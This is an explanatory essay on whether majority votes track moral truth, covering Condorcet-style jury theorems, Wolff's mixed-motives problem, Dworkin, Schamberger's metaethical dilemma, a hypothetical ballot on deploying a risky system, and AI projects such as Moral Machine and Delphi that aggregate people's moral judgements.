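Inferring that the government ought to enact A requires a further premise, such as that governments ought to do whatever suits the majority of voters. This is a moral claim, and the vote on A and B provides no evidence for it. A second vote, on the premise itself, wouldn't help if voters again chose what suited them, because it would show only that most of them would benefit if governments followed the premise.

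How someone understands this premise depends on their view of morality. A realist may think it is true, or may think that a government ought sometimes to protect a minority at the majority's expense. A constructivist would ask whether people would accept it under fair conditions, and might doubt that the 100 patients would. Expressivists and error theorists can support it only on the basis of attitudes that the losing side may not share, which is also how they support fair voting. Moral majoritarianism would make the premise unnecessary, because it holds that the correct public decision is the one that is correct from the majority's standpoint.

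Goldman claimed only that the result is good from the standpoint of democracy's goals, but those goals are also disputed. In *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution*, Dworkin distinguishes two readings of government by the people. On a statistical reading, a democratic decision is some function of what individual citizens want or decide. On a communal reading, the people act together, as an orchestra does when it plays a symphony. Dworkin favours a communal reading that leaves each citizen free to judge for themselves, and argues that, on this reading, many constitutional limits on majorities make a country more democratic. The generalised theorem supports a statistical claim about how many voters got what suited them. Dworkin can accept that claim and still deny that democracy requires the majority to get its way.

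It is easier to defend the weaker premise that the government has some reason to do what suits most voters, though other reasons may outweigh it. This may be enough for a decision about bus timetables, since the stakes are similar for most passengers and hardly anyone else is affected. On the example ballot, the other reasons include the deaths of patients and the possible loss of all future generations, and a large majority doesn't make either of these less serious.

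### When voters answer different questions

Even the claim that A probably suits most voters assumes that they all vote according to what suits them. In 1994 the philosopher Jonathan Wolff showed how misleading a result can be if some do not. The figures from his example, given in Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024), work as follows for 1,000 voters on the example ballot.

Option A is in the interests of 400 voters, and option B is in the interests of the other 600. In each group, 80% believe that B is for the common good and 20% believe that A is. The 400 vote for their own interests, while the 600 vote for the option they believe is for the common good.

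| Voters | Think A is for the common good | Think B is for the common good |
|---|---|---|
| A is in their interests | 80, who vote A | 320, who vote A |
| B is in their interests | 120, who vote A | 480, who vote B |

A wins by 520 votes to 480, although it is in the interests of only 400 voters and only 200 think it is for the common good. Nobody has misjudged their own interests or voted by accident. B would have won by 600 to 400 if everyone had voted for their own interests, and by 800 to 200 if everyone had voted for the common good as they saw it.

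We would also expect A to get 52% if A suited 60% of voters and everyone had a 0.6 chance of judging their own interests correctly. We can't tell from the totals which of these electorates produced them. A larger electorate wouldn't help, since in Wolff's case ten million voters divided in the same proportions would still give A 52%.

Wolff's problem doesn't depend on moral realism. He describes morally motivated people making mistakes about what morality requires, but the arithmetic uses only what people believe about the common good, so an error theorist would still expect A to win.

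The example depends on motives dividing in the same way as interests. If half of each group voted for their own interests and the other half for the common good, A would get only 30% of the vote. Motives are unlikely to match interests so closely in most elections, but a weaker match is plausible here. People who may die during the wait have an urgent reason to vote for their own survival, while healthy people can more easily ask what is right. Still, voters don't always follow their own interests. The economist McMurray gives the example of wealthy people who favour redistribution to the poor.

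Organisers could try to avoid the problem by asking only one question, either which option is better for the voter or which is morally right. But in a secret ballot they can't check that people answered that question. A patient who reads "Which option is right?" may still vote to save her own life. This is why Schamberger (2021), in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, doubts that voters will be both competent and sincere if majority interests make a decision correct.

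### Dworkin's distinction and the example ballot

To choose between the two questions, organisers have to decide whether voters' preferences should settle the matter. Dworkin addressed this in his 1987 essay "Political Equality", which became a chapter of *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). He called an issue choice-sensitive if its correct solution, in words Horn quotes, "depends essentially on the character and distribution of preferences within the political community". Whether a town should build a sports centre or a road is choice-sensitive. Dworkin thought that the number of people in favour of capital punishment or racial discrimination doesn't determine whether it is right, so he called these issues choice-insensitive.

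Dworkin's distinction between choice-sensitive and choice-insensitive issues is about when preferences are morally relevant, not about what makes moral claims true. A realist can treat an issue as choice-sensitive, holding that a town really ought to build whatever its residents prefer. An expressivist who opposes executing prisoners however many people want it can call capital punishment choice-insensitive without accepting moral realism.

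Dworkin thought that choice-insensitive issues were better suited to courts than choice-sensitive ones. Bertram (2005), in *Dworkin on democracy and judicial review*, found this position elusive. Dworkin had also written that it would be "outrageous" if only lawyers and moral philosophers could vote on such issues, and Bertram could find no real argument that judges would answer them better than the electorate. A commenter on Bertram's article asked how anyone can tell which kind of issue they are dealing with and who has the authority to decide.

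We can classify the example ballot by imagining that people's preferences change while everything else stays the same. If everyone in the town stopped wanting a sports centre, the case for building it would disappear. If every living adult wanted to take the 2% risk of extinction, the case against option A would weaken, because adults may generally take risks with their own lives. But it wouldn't disappear, because young children and people not yet born can't agree to the gamble. Similarly, if every healthy person wanted to wait, patients would have just as strong a claim to treatment. The ballot therefore seems mostly choice-insensitive, except where it concerns the risks adults accept for themselves.

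How much of the ballot is choice-sensitive depends on moral questions that divide the voters. Those who think that never existing is no loss to anyone may see the ballot mainly as a way for people now alive to trade risks against benefits, and they will give present preferences a good deal of weight. Those who think that possible people count will say that most of what is at stake belongs to people who have no preferences yet. The two sides would have to settle part of what they are voting about before they could agree on how far the ballot is choice-sensitive.

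The classification also affects who should vote. In *Epistemic Perspectives on Democratic Participation, Freedom and Empowerment*, Ahissar compares direct votes with decisions by elected representatives. She finds that representatives do better when the correct vote is the same for everyone and voters are not very competent, but that direct voting does better as voters become more competent. Direct voting also tends to do better when the correct vote differs from voter to voter, even if voters are only slightly more reliable than chance. People who consider the example ballot choice-sensitive therefore have a good argument for a referendum. Those who think it has one right answer for everyone can accept that argument only if they also think voters are fairly good at recognising it.

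## Moral realism put to the test: Goodin, Spiekermann and Schamberger (2001 to 2023)

Moral realists think that, barring a tie, the example ballot has one right answer for everyone, and that nobody's opinion helps to make it right. This gives a jury theorem a correct answer for voters to find, but it isn't yet a reason to trust the majority. In 2001 Christian List and Robert Goodin extended Condorcet's theorem to votes among more than two options, but most epistemic democrats still wrote little about what would make a political decision correct. In *An epistemic theory of democracy*, Goodin and Spiekermann (2018) set out four possible answers to that question, one of which is moral realism. Schamberger replied that a jury theorem can't support democracy on any of the three answers that cover values.

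### Voters as detectors of moral facts

On the realist view, voters are like smoke alarms. An alarm can sound without a fire or stay silent during one, but neither error affects whether there is a fire. If option A is wrong, a vote for A is a false reading of a fact that the vote can't change. A result of 600 to 400 for option B is 1,000 readings, 600 of which indicate that A is wrong.

Goodin and Spiekermann count a decision as correct if it selects the best option on the agenda, so neither option has to be ideal. A five-year wait might be better than both A and B, but the ballot would still have a correct answer if one of them were better than the other.

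They also think that voters can easily be competent enough. They argue that people who knew nothing would vote at random, and that a little interest or information should make them slightly better than that, so it is hard to see how people in general could be worse. Schamberger disagrees, repeating Estlund's point about systematic prejudice and adding Rawls's warning that self-interest and anxiety distort moral judgement. Prejudice could make voters wrong nearly every time, which is worse than voting at random.

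### Competence when the answer could not have been different

Realists usually think that basic moral truths are necessary. If option A is wrong given the facts on the ballot, it is wrong in every possible world with the same facts. This makes the standard definition of competence puzzling, because it requires a voter to be likely to choose A if A is right and B if B is right. If B is necessarily right, there is no possible situation in which A is right, and so no fact about how voters would behave in one.

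Arithmetic raises the same puzzle. The number 391 is 17 times 23, so it could not have been prime. Yet some pupils are better than others at telling whether numbers like 391 are prime. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, distinguishes two ways to make sense of such an ability, though he doesn't discuss moral truths.

One way to define competence is to hold fixed the question and everything that could influence several voters at once, such as the evidence, the public debate and the room temperature. Competence is then the probability that a voter answers this particular question correctly under these conditions. This definition works for necessary truths, and it is plausible that the votes are independent because the common influences no longer vary. But an observer can't tell whether competence is above one half. She may see that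 the debate is leading nearly everyone to favour B, and infer that competence is close to 1 if B is right and close to 0 if A is right. To know which, she would already have to know the answer. Dietrich concludes that assessing the voters' competence might be even harder than answering the question.

The other way is to treat the question as a random draw from a class of similar questions. A voter's competence is then the share of questions in that class that the voter gets right. Dietrich thinks that most people's competence is above one half for any natural class, because misleading questions are the exception. But competence on moral questions depends heavily on which class is chosen. A voter might be right about 70% of moral questions in general but only 35% of those about people not yet born, and the example ballot belongs to both classes.

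Independence also fails once the question can vary, because common causes then make voters err together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared language and concepts among these causes, and a shared moral upbringing could easily be another.

For example, suppose a society has a 60% chance of bringing people up to weigh the interests of future generations properly, which gives each voter a competence of 0.7 on the example ballot, and a 40% chance of teaching them to neglect those interests, which gives each voter a competence of 0.3. Average competence is 0.54. If the voters' errors were independent, a majority of 1,001 voters would be right with probability 0.99. Because they share an upbringing, the probability is only 0.6, and adding a million voters with the same upbringing would not raise it.

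Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call voter independence "notoriously violated". They prove a weaker theorem, in which larger groups do better but remain fallible. This theorem still gives a realist a reason to prefer a large vote to a small one.

Realists can also interpret the probabilities as an observer's confidence. Someone who can't factorise 391 may reasonably be unsure whether it is prime, and may learn something from a show of hands. As Dietrich points out, p then measures how much the observer trusts a voter, which may have little to do with how reliable the voter is.

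### Four ways to find a right answer

Goodin and Spiekermann's book is mainly about ordinary factual truths, but it also considers how a jury theorem could apply to values. Schamberger quotes their definitions at length. He adds to their definition of moral realism the requirement that moral facts be independent of people's attitudes.

In their version of conventionalism, a community's prevailing norms are the ones its people generally endorse on reflection. A voter is competent if she can usually tell what those norms recommend.

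Moral majoritarianism is meant for communities that lack even this much agreement. People with different values have different correct answers, but the community has to adopt one option, and Goodin and Spiekermann think it should be the one that is correct for the majority. This position fits List and Spiekermann's account of voter-specific truths. Moral separability avoids the problem by applying jury theorems only to the factual part of a decision.

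Goodin and Spiekermann are inclined to think that realism, conventionalism, majoritarianism, separability, or any combination of them would make jury theorems relevant to politics. This is reasonable if we consider only the formula, because the first three views each provide a procedure-independent standard and separability needs one only for facts.

However, Goodin and Spiekermann add that majoritarianism needs constraints to prevent the majority from becoming tyrannical. If the majority's standpoint determines what counts as tyranny, the constraints can't restrain the majority. If something else determines it, some decisions are wrong despite being correct from the majority's standpoint, and majoritarians have to explain why. Patients who would die during the ten-year wait could appeal to these constraints against B, and defenders of future generations could appeal to them against A. It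 is also unclear who belongs to the community. If it includes future members, they may well outnumber its present members, and today's majority may not share their standpoint.

### Why it is hard to separate facts from values

The example ballot deliberately separates facts from values. All the voters accept the figures, so someone who applies jury theorems only to facts can't apply one to this ballot. Real decisions rarely separate the two so clearly, and Schamberger reports that Goodin and Spiekermann themselves consider a sharp separation unworkable in practice. He gives climate change, pandemics and financial crises as examples of problems in which legislators have to weigh values against factual constraints. Even the figure of 2% could depend on values, because forecasters have to decide how much evidence they need before they report a danger, and that depends partly on how bad it would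 be to miss one.

Voting on each question separately might be much more reliable. Suppose that waiting is right only because the risk is high and future people matter as much as present ones, and that a voter will choose to wait only if she believes both. She has a 0.8 chance of being right about the risk and, independently, a 0.6 chance of being right about future people. Her chance of voting to wait is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is below half even though she is more likely than not to be right on each question. With 1,001 such voters, the probability of a majority for waiting is only about 0.10, whereas separate votes on the two questions would almost certainly get both right.

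A separate vote on how much future people matter can be right only if that question has a right answer, which is the assumption moral separability was meant to avoid. Success on the factual question also can't show that voters would do well on the moral one. Williams points out that even experts who agree on the facts often disagree about values, so at best a few of them are right about both.

### Schamberger's argument from disagreement

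Voters' competence about moral facts is hard to judge directly, so Schamberger looks for signs of it in the decisions of real legislatures. He argues against combining realism with a jury theorem as follows.

1. If moral realism is true, moral facts don't keep changing, and they don't differ from country to country.
2. If legislators satisfy the conditions of the jury theorem, a legislature with several hundred members will almost always choose correctly.
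3. If both are true, democratic legislatures should therefore show a striking measure of agreement.
4. They don't. Some parliaments have legalised same-sex marriage, active euthanasia or certain drugs while others have refused, and majority opinion on most issues is always changing.
5. So if moral realism is true, legislators do not satisfy the conditions.

Schamberger accepts that legislators in some countries may be good judges of moral facts, and that democracies have agreed, probably correctly, to abolish slavery and protect free speech. He disputes the general claim that real democracies are very likely to decide correctly.

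The disagreement he describes is far greater than the classic theorem implies. A parliament of 600 members, each with competence 0.55, is right with probability about 0.99. Two such parliaments disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%. If 18 of 30 parliaments legalise something and 12 refuse, two chosen at random will disagree about half the time.

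But parliaments can disagree often and still be fairly reliable. Suppose that any two of them disagree on 40% of moral questions, and let q be the probability that a parliament is right. Then 2q(1 − q) = 0.4, so q is about 0.72 or 0.28. The argument therefore refutes the claim that parliaments are nearly infallible, but they could still be right about 72% of the time.

Schamberger allows that the condition that fails might not be competence. A shared national upbringing gives good reason to suspect that it is independence. If people in the same country tend to make the same moral mistakes, and these mistakes differ between countries, parliaments will often disagree however many members they have. The encyclopedia's entry on jury theorems regards the infallibility of huge groups as untenable anyway, and suggests that if a theorem implies it, that might be an argument against the theorem's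 premises. A realist who relies on Dietrich and Spiekermann's weaker theorem should already expect much disagreement.

### How realists might explain the disagreement

Realists could make the weaker claim that democracies are more reliable than other governments, and point out that dictatorships and theocracies disagree among themselves even more. Schamberger accepts that democracies agree more, but replies that they still agree much less than realism and the theorem together predict, so the theorem can't support even this weaker claim. This seems too strict, because we would expect more reliable governments to disagree less. If democracies are right 70% of the time, two of them will disagree on 42% of questions, while two governments that are right 60% of the time will disagree on 48%. However, two governments that were right only 30% of the time would also disagree on 42%.

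Another possibility is that democracies are young and will converge on the right answers as they mature. When Schamberger wrote, more and more countries were allowing same-sex marriage, and no parliament had repealed its own law. He considers this a special case because it concerns a civil right that states had denied for arbitrary reasons, and he sees no such trend in welfare spending or market regulation. He also warns that countries can converge on a mistake. Many Western states had restricted immigration and asylum, and he doubts they were right, since most political philosophers would presumably disapprove. The warning is fair, but he is checking voters' judgements against philosophers', and someone who trusted voters more could do the reverse.

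Wide acceptance might itself be a moral reason for a law, as the philosopher Fabian Wendt has argued, and what people accept varies between countries. Schamberger agrees that acceptance counts for something, but thinks it explains only minor differences, because stronger reasons can outweigh it. If one country permits active euthanasia and another punishes it, he thinks one of them has a bad or unjust law, however many of its citizens accept the law.

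Schamberger considers the appeal to local conditions perhaps the strongest reply. Lying is usually wrong but may be right if it saves a life. Similarly, a law could be right in one country and wrong in another even if the same basic moral principles apply in both. A utilitarian might favour public money for churches in a devout country and oppose it in a secular one. Schamberger accepts this, but he observes that utilitarians rarely reach opposite conclusions for different countries on momentous issues such as abortion, euthanasia or nuclear disarmament. On these issues, the people directly affected have so much at stake that their interests usually outweigh other people's preferences.

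He also imagines that British and American legislators swap seats after living in each other's countries long enough to know them well. He expects the British to raise American spending on health care and cut the military budget, and the Americans to push British policy in the opposite direction. If so, differences between the countries explain only part of the difference in their laws, and the legislators' own outlooks explain the rest. His prediction is only a guess, though a plausible one. A realist who attributes the differing outlooks to national upbringing can accept it, because the legislators would take their upbringing with them.

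Schamberger concedes that a version of realism could make moral facts so sensitive to local circumstances that opposite policies were both correct. But epistemic democrats who adopted this version could no longer claim, as Goodin and Spiekermann do, that their theory is compatible with a wide range of views about morality.

### A risk that every country shares

Disagreement is harder to explain by local conditions when the risk is human extinction. Suppose several countries hold the example ballot on whether anyone in the world should deploy the system now. Option A is then the same event for all of them and exposes all their populations to the same 2% risk. Countries may still differ in what they would gain, since one with more curable disease loses more by waiting. But for a realist, all these gains and losses count toward a single answer, so if two countries vote differently and the options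 are not equally good, one of the majorities is wrong.

Schamberger's argument is therefore stronger here than for tax rates or church funding. If ten countries each polled 1,001 voters with competence 0.55, and all the errors were independent, the probability that all ten majorities agreed would be about 0.99. A six-to-four split would be very strong evidence that the voters had not met the theorem's conditions.

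The defence regains some force if each country asks only whether it should deploy the system itself. Suppose one country knows that a rival will deploy next month regardless, while another knows that everyone else will follow its example. Waiting would barely reduce the risk in the first case but could reduce it greatly in the second, so different answers might both be correct. But a country can't justify option A merely by saying that its citizens enjoy taking risks, because the gamble also exposes people in other countries who may not.

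Agreement would be less informative than disagreement. If all ten countries voted for A, the voters might have made the same mistake everywhere, since none of them belongs to a future generation.

### When the community decides what is correct

Politicians who want to be re-elected may follow their voters' values rather than their own. Schamberger replies that such politicians are not trying to track independent moral facts. Either they vote insincerely, which violates a condition of the theorem, or they sincerely believe that prevailing values or majority opinion makes a decision correct. If they believe this, they have given up realism for conventionalism or majoritarianism, which the other half of his dilemma covers.

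Both views seem to make competence easier to achieve. Representatives can ask social scientists about their community's norms and read opinion polls to learn what the majority wants. But Schamberger doubts that enough of them vote according to those norms or wishes. Some vote for what they think is in the national interest, some follow their conscience, as certain constitutions require, and others obey their party. This is a version of Wolff's problem of mixed motives. Schamberger concludes that we can't expect representatives to be both competent and sincere by conventionalist or majoritarian standards, so the theorem's conditions fail here too.

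He adds that people who follow their conscience will probably only rarely vote as the community's values recommend. That is hard to believe, because people acquire much of their conscience from their community. If 70% of its members think that gambles like option A are wrong, and this is enough to make it a prevailing value, then a randomly chosen member who votes her conscience has a 0.7 chance of choosing the option that conventionalists consider correct. The formula requires correct votes, and voters can cast them without thinking about prevailing values. Party discipline is a more serious problem, because hundreds of votes may then reflect the judgement of only a few leaders.

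This defence of conventionalism makes the vote less interesting, however. If people vote according to their consciences, a majority for B shows that most people's consciences oppose A, which a good opinion poll could also show. The prevailing values may also not cover the example ballot. A community may have norms against endangering strangers and equally firm norms in favour of treating the sick, but none about what to do when the two conflict on this scale. The ballot would then have no correct answer for a conventionalist, however large the majority.

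Schamberger also complains that these views leave too little room to criticise majorities. If a community's values condemn same-sex marriage, conventionalists have to call a ban on it correct, even if they personally support same-sex marriage. Majoritarians have to say the same if most citizens disapprove of it. Conventionalists can object that a decision misrepresents the community's values, and majoritarians can object that it no longer matches the majority's opinion, but neither can say that the values or the majority are mistaken.

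There is more room for criticism than this suggests. Reformers often accuse a community of betraying principles it claims to hold, and conventionalists can agree with them. Majoritarians can also appeal to the constraints against tyranny, if they can explain where those come from. But conventionalists still can't say, as some campaigners for B would like to, that the gamble would be wrong even in a society that welcomed it.

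The risk of extinction creates a further difficulty for conventionalists. Suppose one country's values favour option A and its neighbour's values condemn it. If the first country deploys the system, both populations face the same risk. Conventionalists can say that deployment is right by one set of values and wrong by the other, but they can't say which set applies to a decision that might kill both. They could treat all humanity as the community, but only if humanity has prevailing values on the matter.

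Schamberger describes his dilemma as a plea to epistemic democrats to repair the metaethical basis of their theory rather than a final blow, which is roughly accurate. The dilemma shows that none of these views makes a majority almost certain to be right merely because the electorate is large. Real majorities may still sometimes be good evidence of what is right, but we need to know more about the voters to find out.

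### What a 60 to 40 vote implies about competence

Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, suggest that the result of a vote can help us judge the voters' competence. In a large group, the share of correct votes will be close to the voters' average competence. If 60% choose one option and 40% the other, average competence must therefore be either about 0.6, in which case the majority is almost certainly right, or about 0.4, in which case it is almost certainly wrong. We then have to decide which figure is more credible for voters on that subject.

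This method is attractive partly because it takes the size of the majority into account. In the standard theorem, a 51% majority among millions of competent voters is almost as certain to be right as a 70% majority, which strikes many people as absurd. Goodin and Estlund point out that someone who gives voters the benefit of the doubt will find it hard to believe that their competence is only 0.3, but not that it is 0.49. Such a person can therefore trust a large majority more than a small one.

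Goodin and Estlund leave open whether voters deserve the benefit of the doubt. In one of their examples, an electorate that is 90% white and 10% black splits 90% to 10% on a racially charged issue. We should suspect that people voted along racial lines, not that they were 90% accurate. They also mention the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which the US Senate passed by 88 votes to 2. It is hard to believe that the senators had a competence of either 0.98 or 0.02. More probably, they all relied on the same false information from President Johnson, so their votes were not independent.

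Williams objects that this kind of evidence is too imprecise. It may show that some voters followed their interests or an opinion leader, but not whether enough did so to change the result. He also sees no reason to presume that ordinary people are competent in politics, since nobody presumes they are competent in mechanical engineering.

### Voters who are all alive now

On the example ballot, a majority for waiting (option B) is better evidence than an equally large majority for deploying now (option A), other things being equal. The benefits of deploying now go to people alive today, including every voter, while most of the people whom extinction would prevent from living can't vote. If 60% choose A, an obvious explanation is that voters gave too little weight to future people, which makes a competence of 0.4 at least as credible as 0.6. If 60% choose B, that bias can't explain the result,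 because it would have pushed people towards A.

Other things may not be equal, though. Extinction would also kill the voters, so healthy people could choose B to protect themselves. Some people may vote for delay whenever they hear the word "extinction". Goodin and Estlund would advise us to look at who voted for what. If B's 600 votes all came from the 900 healthy voters, while all 100 seriously ill voters chose A, health would be a likely explanation. If ill and healthy people supported B in similar proportions, we would have more reason to think they had tried to answer the moral question.

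No such breakdown can reveal a bias that all the voters share. In Goodin and Estlund's example, the racial pattern was visible only because black citizens voted. Goodin and Spiekermann hope that democracies reduce bias by giving every adult a vote, which makes the electorate more diverse. But people who don't exist yet can't vote, so a bias against them that all the voters share would remain hidden.

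Bias towards the present also undermines the choice between 0.6 and 0.4, because that choice assumes that voters are equally competent whichever option is right. Suppose an observer expects 45% of voters to choose B if B is right, but only 25% if A is right. Voters' competence is then 0.45 if B is right and 0.75 if A is right. If B loses by 450 votes to 550, the result is overwhelming evidence that B is right. Anyone who knew the size of the bias could therefore correct for it.

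Researchers could estimate the bias by testing voters on easier questions. Hannon, in *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*, suggests judging democracies in less controversial areas and extending the verdict to more controversial ones. Researchers could look at how past electorates treated people who were not yet born but are now adults, for example in decisions about pollution or public debt. But good results on these questions might not carry over to harder ones. Williams compares this inference to trusting a thermometer because it is accurate at boiling point, when impurities in the mercury might make it wrong at every other temperature. An electorate that protected future generations from pollution might still misjudge a small risk of human extinction.

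Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a bias. If merely possible people have a claim to exist, voters who ignore them make a moral mistake, and their competence on the example ballot may be well below one half. If never existing is no loss to anyone, much of what looks like bias is a correct judgement about whose interests are at stake. Researchers therefore can't measure the voters' competence without taking a side on one of the main questions the vote was supposed to help answer.

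## Votes on moral questions in AI design (2017 to 2026)

Engineers have less room than political theorists to leave open how well people judge moral questions, because a self-driving car has to do something when its brakes fail, and moral philosophers don't agree on what. Since 2017, several groups of AI researchers have therefore collected large numbers of people's moral judgements and combined them. It is often unclear whether they took the result to be a discovery about morality, a summary of opinion or a fair way to settle a dispute. This matters because a jury theorem can support the result only if the moral question had a correct answer to discover.

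### The Moral Machine vote

The best-known attempt used data from Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should sacrifice. Each session presents 13 such dilemmas. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 of these choices, from 1,303,778 people, to build a system that could choose for the car.

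Their method starts from people's choices between pairs of outcomes and uses them to estimate each person's preferences. It describes every outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many pregnant women or dogs would die, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The researchers estimate how much weight each person gives to each number. A person's score for an outcome is then the sum of the numbers multiplied by the weights. Because people are not perfectly consistent, the probability that someone chooses outcome x over outcome z is

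Φ(β · x − β · z).

Here β is the person's list of weights, β · x is their score for x, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.84.

The researchers then average everyone's weights into a single list. When the car faces a new dilemma, the system uses the averaged weights to score each outcome and picks the one with the highest score. It would do this only if the car had no technical way to avoid the accident and the law did not settle what to do. The system relies on a prediction of what people would want, not on a vote about the dilemma itself.

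Averaging weights can give a different result from counting votes. Suppose two people favour outcome X by one point each and a third favours outcome Z by four points. X wins the vote two to one, but Z wins when the weights are averaged. In this model, people who answer more consistently get larger weights, whereas Rawls gave confident voters no extra weight.

Such reversals seem to have been rare. In 3,000 test dilemmas with two options each, the averaged model picked the same winner as a simulated vote of the individual models 98.2% of the time, and with ten options, 95.1%. Noothigattu and colleagues call this accuracy, but it measures only how well the averaged model matches the individual models. It doesn't measure whether the car would do the right thing, or even whether it would do what the 1.3 million people wanted, since each had made only about 14 choices. In a separate test with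 artificial voters, the system needed 30 choices per voter to find the right winner 84% of the time, and 100 choices to reach 92%.

The system itself doesn't assume that any outcome is morally correct. Its designers describe the lack of agreed "ground-truth" ethical principles as the main obstacle to automating moral decisions, and argue that combining people's opinions avoids this problem. In their account, the car chooses whatever society views as least catastrophic. They take no position on whether moral truths exist. If anyone establishes ethical principles later, engineers could build them in and use the vote only where the principles give no answer.

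Their discussion of errors is closer to a jury theorem. Some visitors to the website may have been careless or poorly informed, and the researchers expect much of this noise to cancel out. They also quote a suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that a combined view could be morally better than any individual's, because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" would cancel out. The two claims need different assumptions. Someone who clicks the wrong picture has misreported their own preference, and averaging can reduce that kind of error whether or not there are moral truths. But people can make moral mistakes only if there is a moral standard to get wrong. Averaging also removes only the mistakes that differ from person to person, so the system will reproduce any mistake that most visitors share, such as undervaluing the elderly.

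A similar system could not yet handle the example ballot. As its designers acknowledge, the Moral Machine data contain no information about probabilities or degrees of harm, so weights learned from them can't reflect the difference between a 2% and a 0.5% chance of disaster.

### How averaging treats a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how this kind of averaging affects people who disagree with most others. For simplicity, they divided the population into a majority and a minority, with everyone in a group having the same preferences. Each group's list of weights can then be drawn as an arrow, and a wider angle between the arrows means more disagreement. If dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction, two groups whose arrows are at right angles disagree on half of them.

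Suppose the majority has 600 people and the minority 400. The averaged arrow lies between the two groups' arrows but closer to the majority's. If the two arrows are at right angles and everyone is honest, the minority wins about 37% of disputes, slightly less than its 40% share of the population. If the angle is 150 degrees, the groups disagree on five-sixths of all dilemmas, and the minority wins only about 26% of disputes. The minority wins a smaller share of disputes as its disagreement with the majority grows.

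The minority does even worse if people misreport their preferences to influence the average. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches its own true preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group could do better by changing its report. With a 40% minority, a stable outcome exists only if the angle is below about 138 degrees.

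Taking the median of each weight instead of the average doesn't help the minority. More than half the population reports the majority's value for every weight, so that value is always the median. The majority therefore wins every dispute, even if everyone is honest. If one person were chosen at random and that person's preferences were used, the minority would win 40% of disputes on average and nobody would have a reason to lie. Economists have criticised this method, called random dictatorship, because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person chosen.

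Whether these results are unfair depends on what the votes are for. If they are evidence of a correct answer, there is no reason for a minority to win a proportionate share of disputes. With 1,001 voters of competence 0.55, majority rule would be right with probability about 0.999, while random dictatorship would be right with probability only 0.55. Giving the minority its share would lead to the wrong option more often. But if the votes are claims to influence a shared decision, a group that makes up 40% of the population and wins 26% of disputes has grounds for complaint. Feffer and colleagues judge methods mainly by the minority's share, so they treat votes as claims to influence, which requires a view about fairness but not necessarily a realist one.

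A proportionate share also makes more sense for repeated decisions. Self-driving cars might face many dilemmas, and a minority could get its way in some of them. The example ballot is held only once, so the 400 people who favour deployment could receive their share only as a 40% chance of winning.

### Guessing the number of marbles

The Delphi researchers considered more directly whether combined moral judgements are evidence of moral truth. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, most of them made by paid online workers. Delphi rates helping a friend as good and helping a friend spread fake news as bad. On examples it had not seen, its accuracy, again measured as agreement with people's judgements, was 92.8%, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model of the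 time.

Jiang and colleagues say they aimed to describe moral opinion, and they compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports what people in many countries believe without endorsing it. They don't recommend using Delphi to make decisions. They discuss how moral realists and anti-realists could interpret its judgements, but don't side with either. Realists could compare the judgements to guesses at the number of marbles in a jar. The average of many guesses is often close even when individual guesses are far out, and averaging many moral judgements might likewise approach an objective truth. Anti-realists could instead treat the judgements as a first approximation of the material from which people construct a morality.

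The analogy with marbles assumes that high and low guesses roughly balance. If a jar holds 1,000 marbles but the shape of the glass makes people guess 800 on average, a million guesses will still average about 800. We can check the guesses by emptying the jar and counting, but Black objected to Condorcet that nothing similar is possible for an election. The analogy therefore illustrates what a realist would like to be true of moral judgements, but gives no reason to think it is true. It would work equally well for a conventionalist, who would replace the marbles with a community's prevailing values.

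On the constructive reading, people's judgements are where moral reasoning starts. Jiang and colleagues connect this reading with reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. A good principle can overrule a popular judgement, so a large majority doesn't settle what is right. To apply a jury theorem, a constructivist would have to treat people's answers as predictions of where this process would end, but people who say it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning are probably not predicting that.

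Besides relying on popular judgement, Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and used extra training to reduce social biases. They point out that the declaration excludes some opinions, such as support for slavery. Someone who thinks popular opinion makes a moral judgement correct could justify excluding those opinions only if most people endorsed the declaration.

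### Evidence or compromise

These projects differ in how they use people's disagreements. In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Pamela Robinson sets out the options for an "AI Decider" that has to act even though the people affected disagree. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, the system should treat their opinions as evidence. If Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, there is no truth to find, so the system should look for a fair compromise. Robinson argues that it isn't obvious which approach suits a moral disagreement. The system could also apply a moral theory or principle without using people's opinions.

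Suppose the example ballot is 600 to 400 for waiting. Under what Robinson calls a moral solution, the system might apply utilitarianism, or the principles people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, and could ignore the count. Under a compromise solution, it would use the count to reach a fair settlement, perhaps option B or a five-year wait. Under an epistemic solution, it would treat the count as evidence about which option is right.

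An epistemic solution need not follow the majority. The most popular version weights each moral view by the probability that it is correct, then chooses the option with the greatest expected moral value. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people hold that deploying now is 5 points better than waiting, while the other 100 hold that it is 100 points worse. If the system uses these shares as probabilities, the expected value of deploying rather than waiting is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5, so it waits. If it instead uses a jury theorem and assumes that each voter has a 0.55 probability of being right, there is almost no chance that the 100 are right, so it deploys. Anyone who treats votes as evidence must therefore decide how strong that evidence is.

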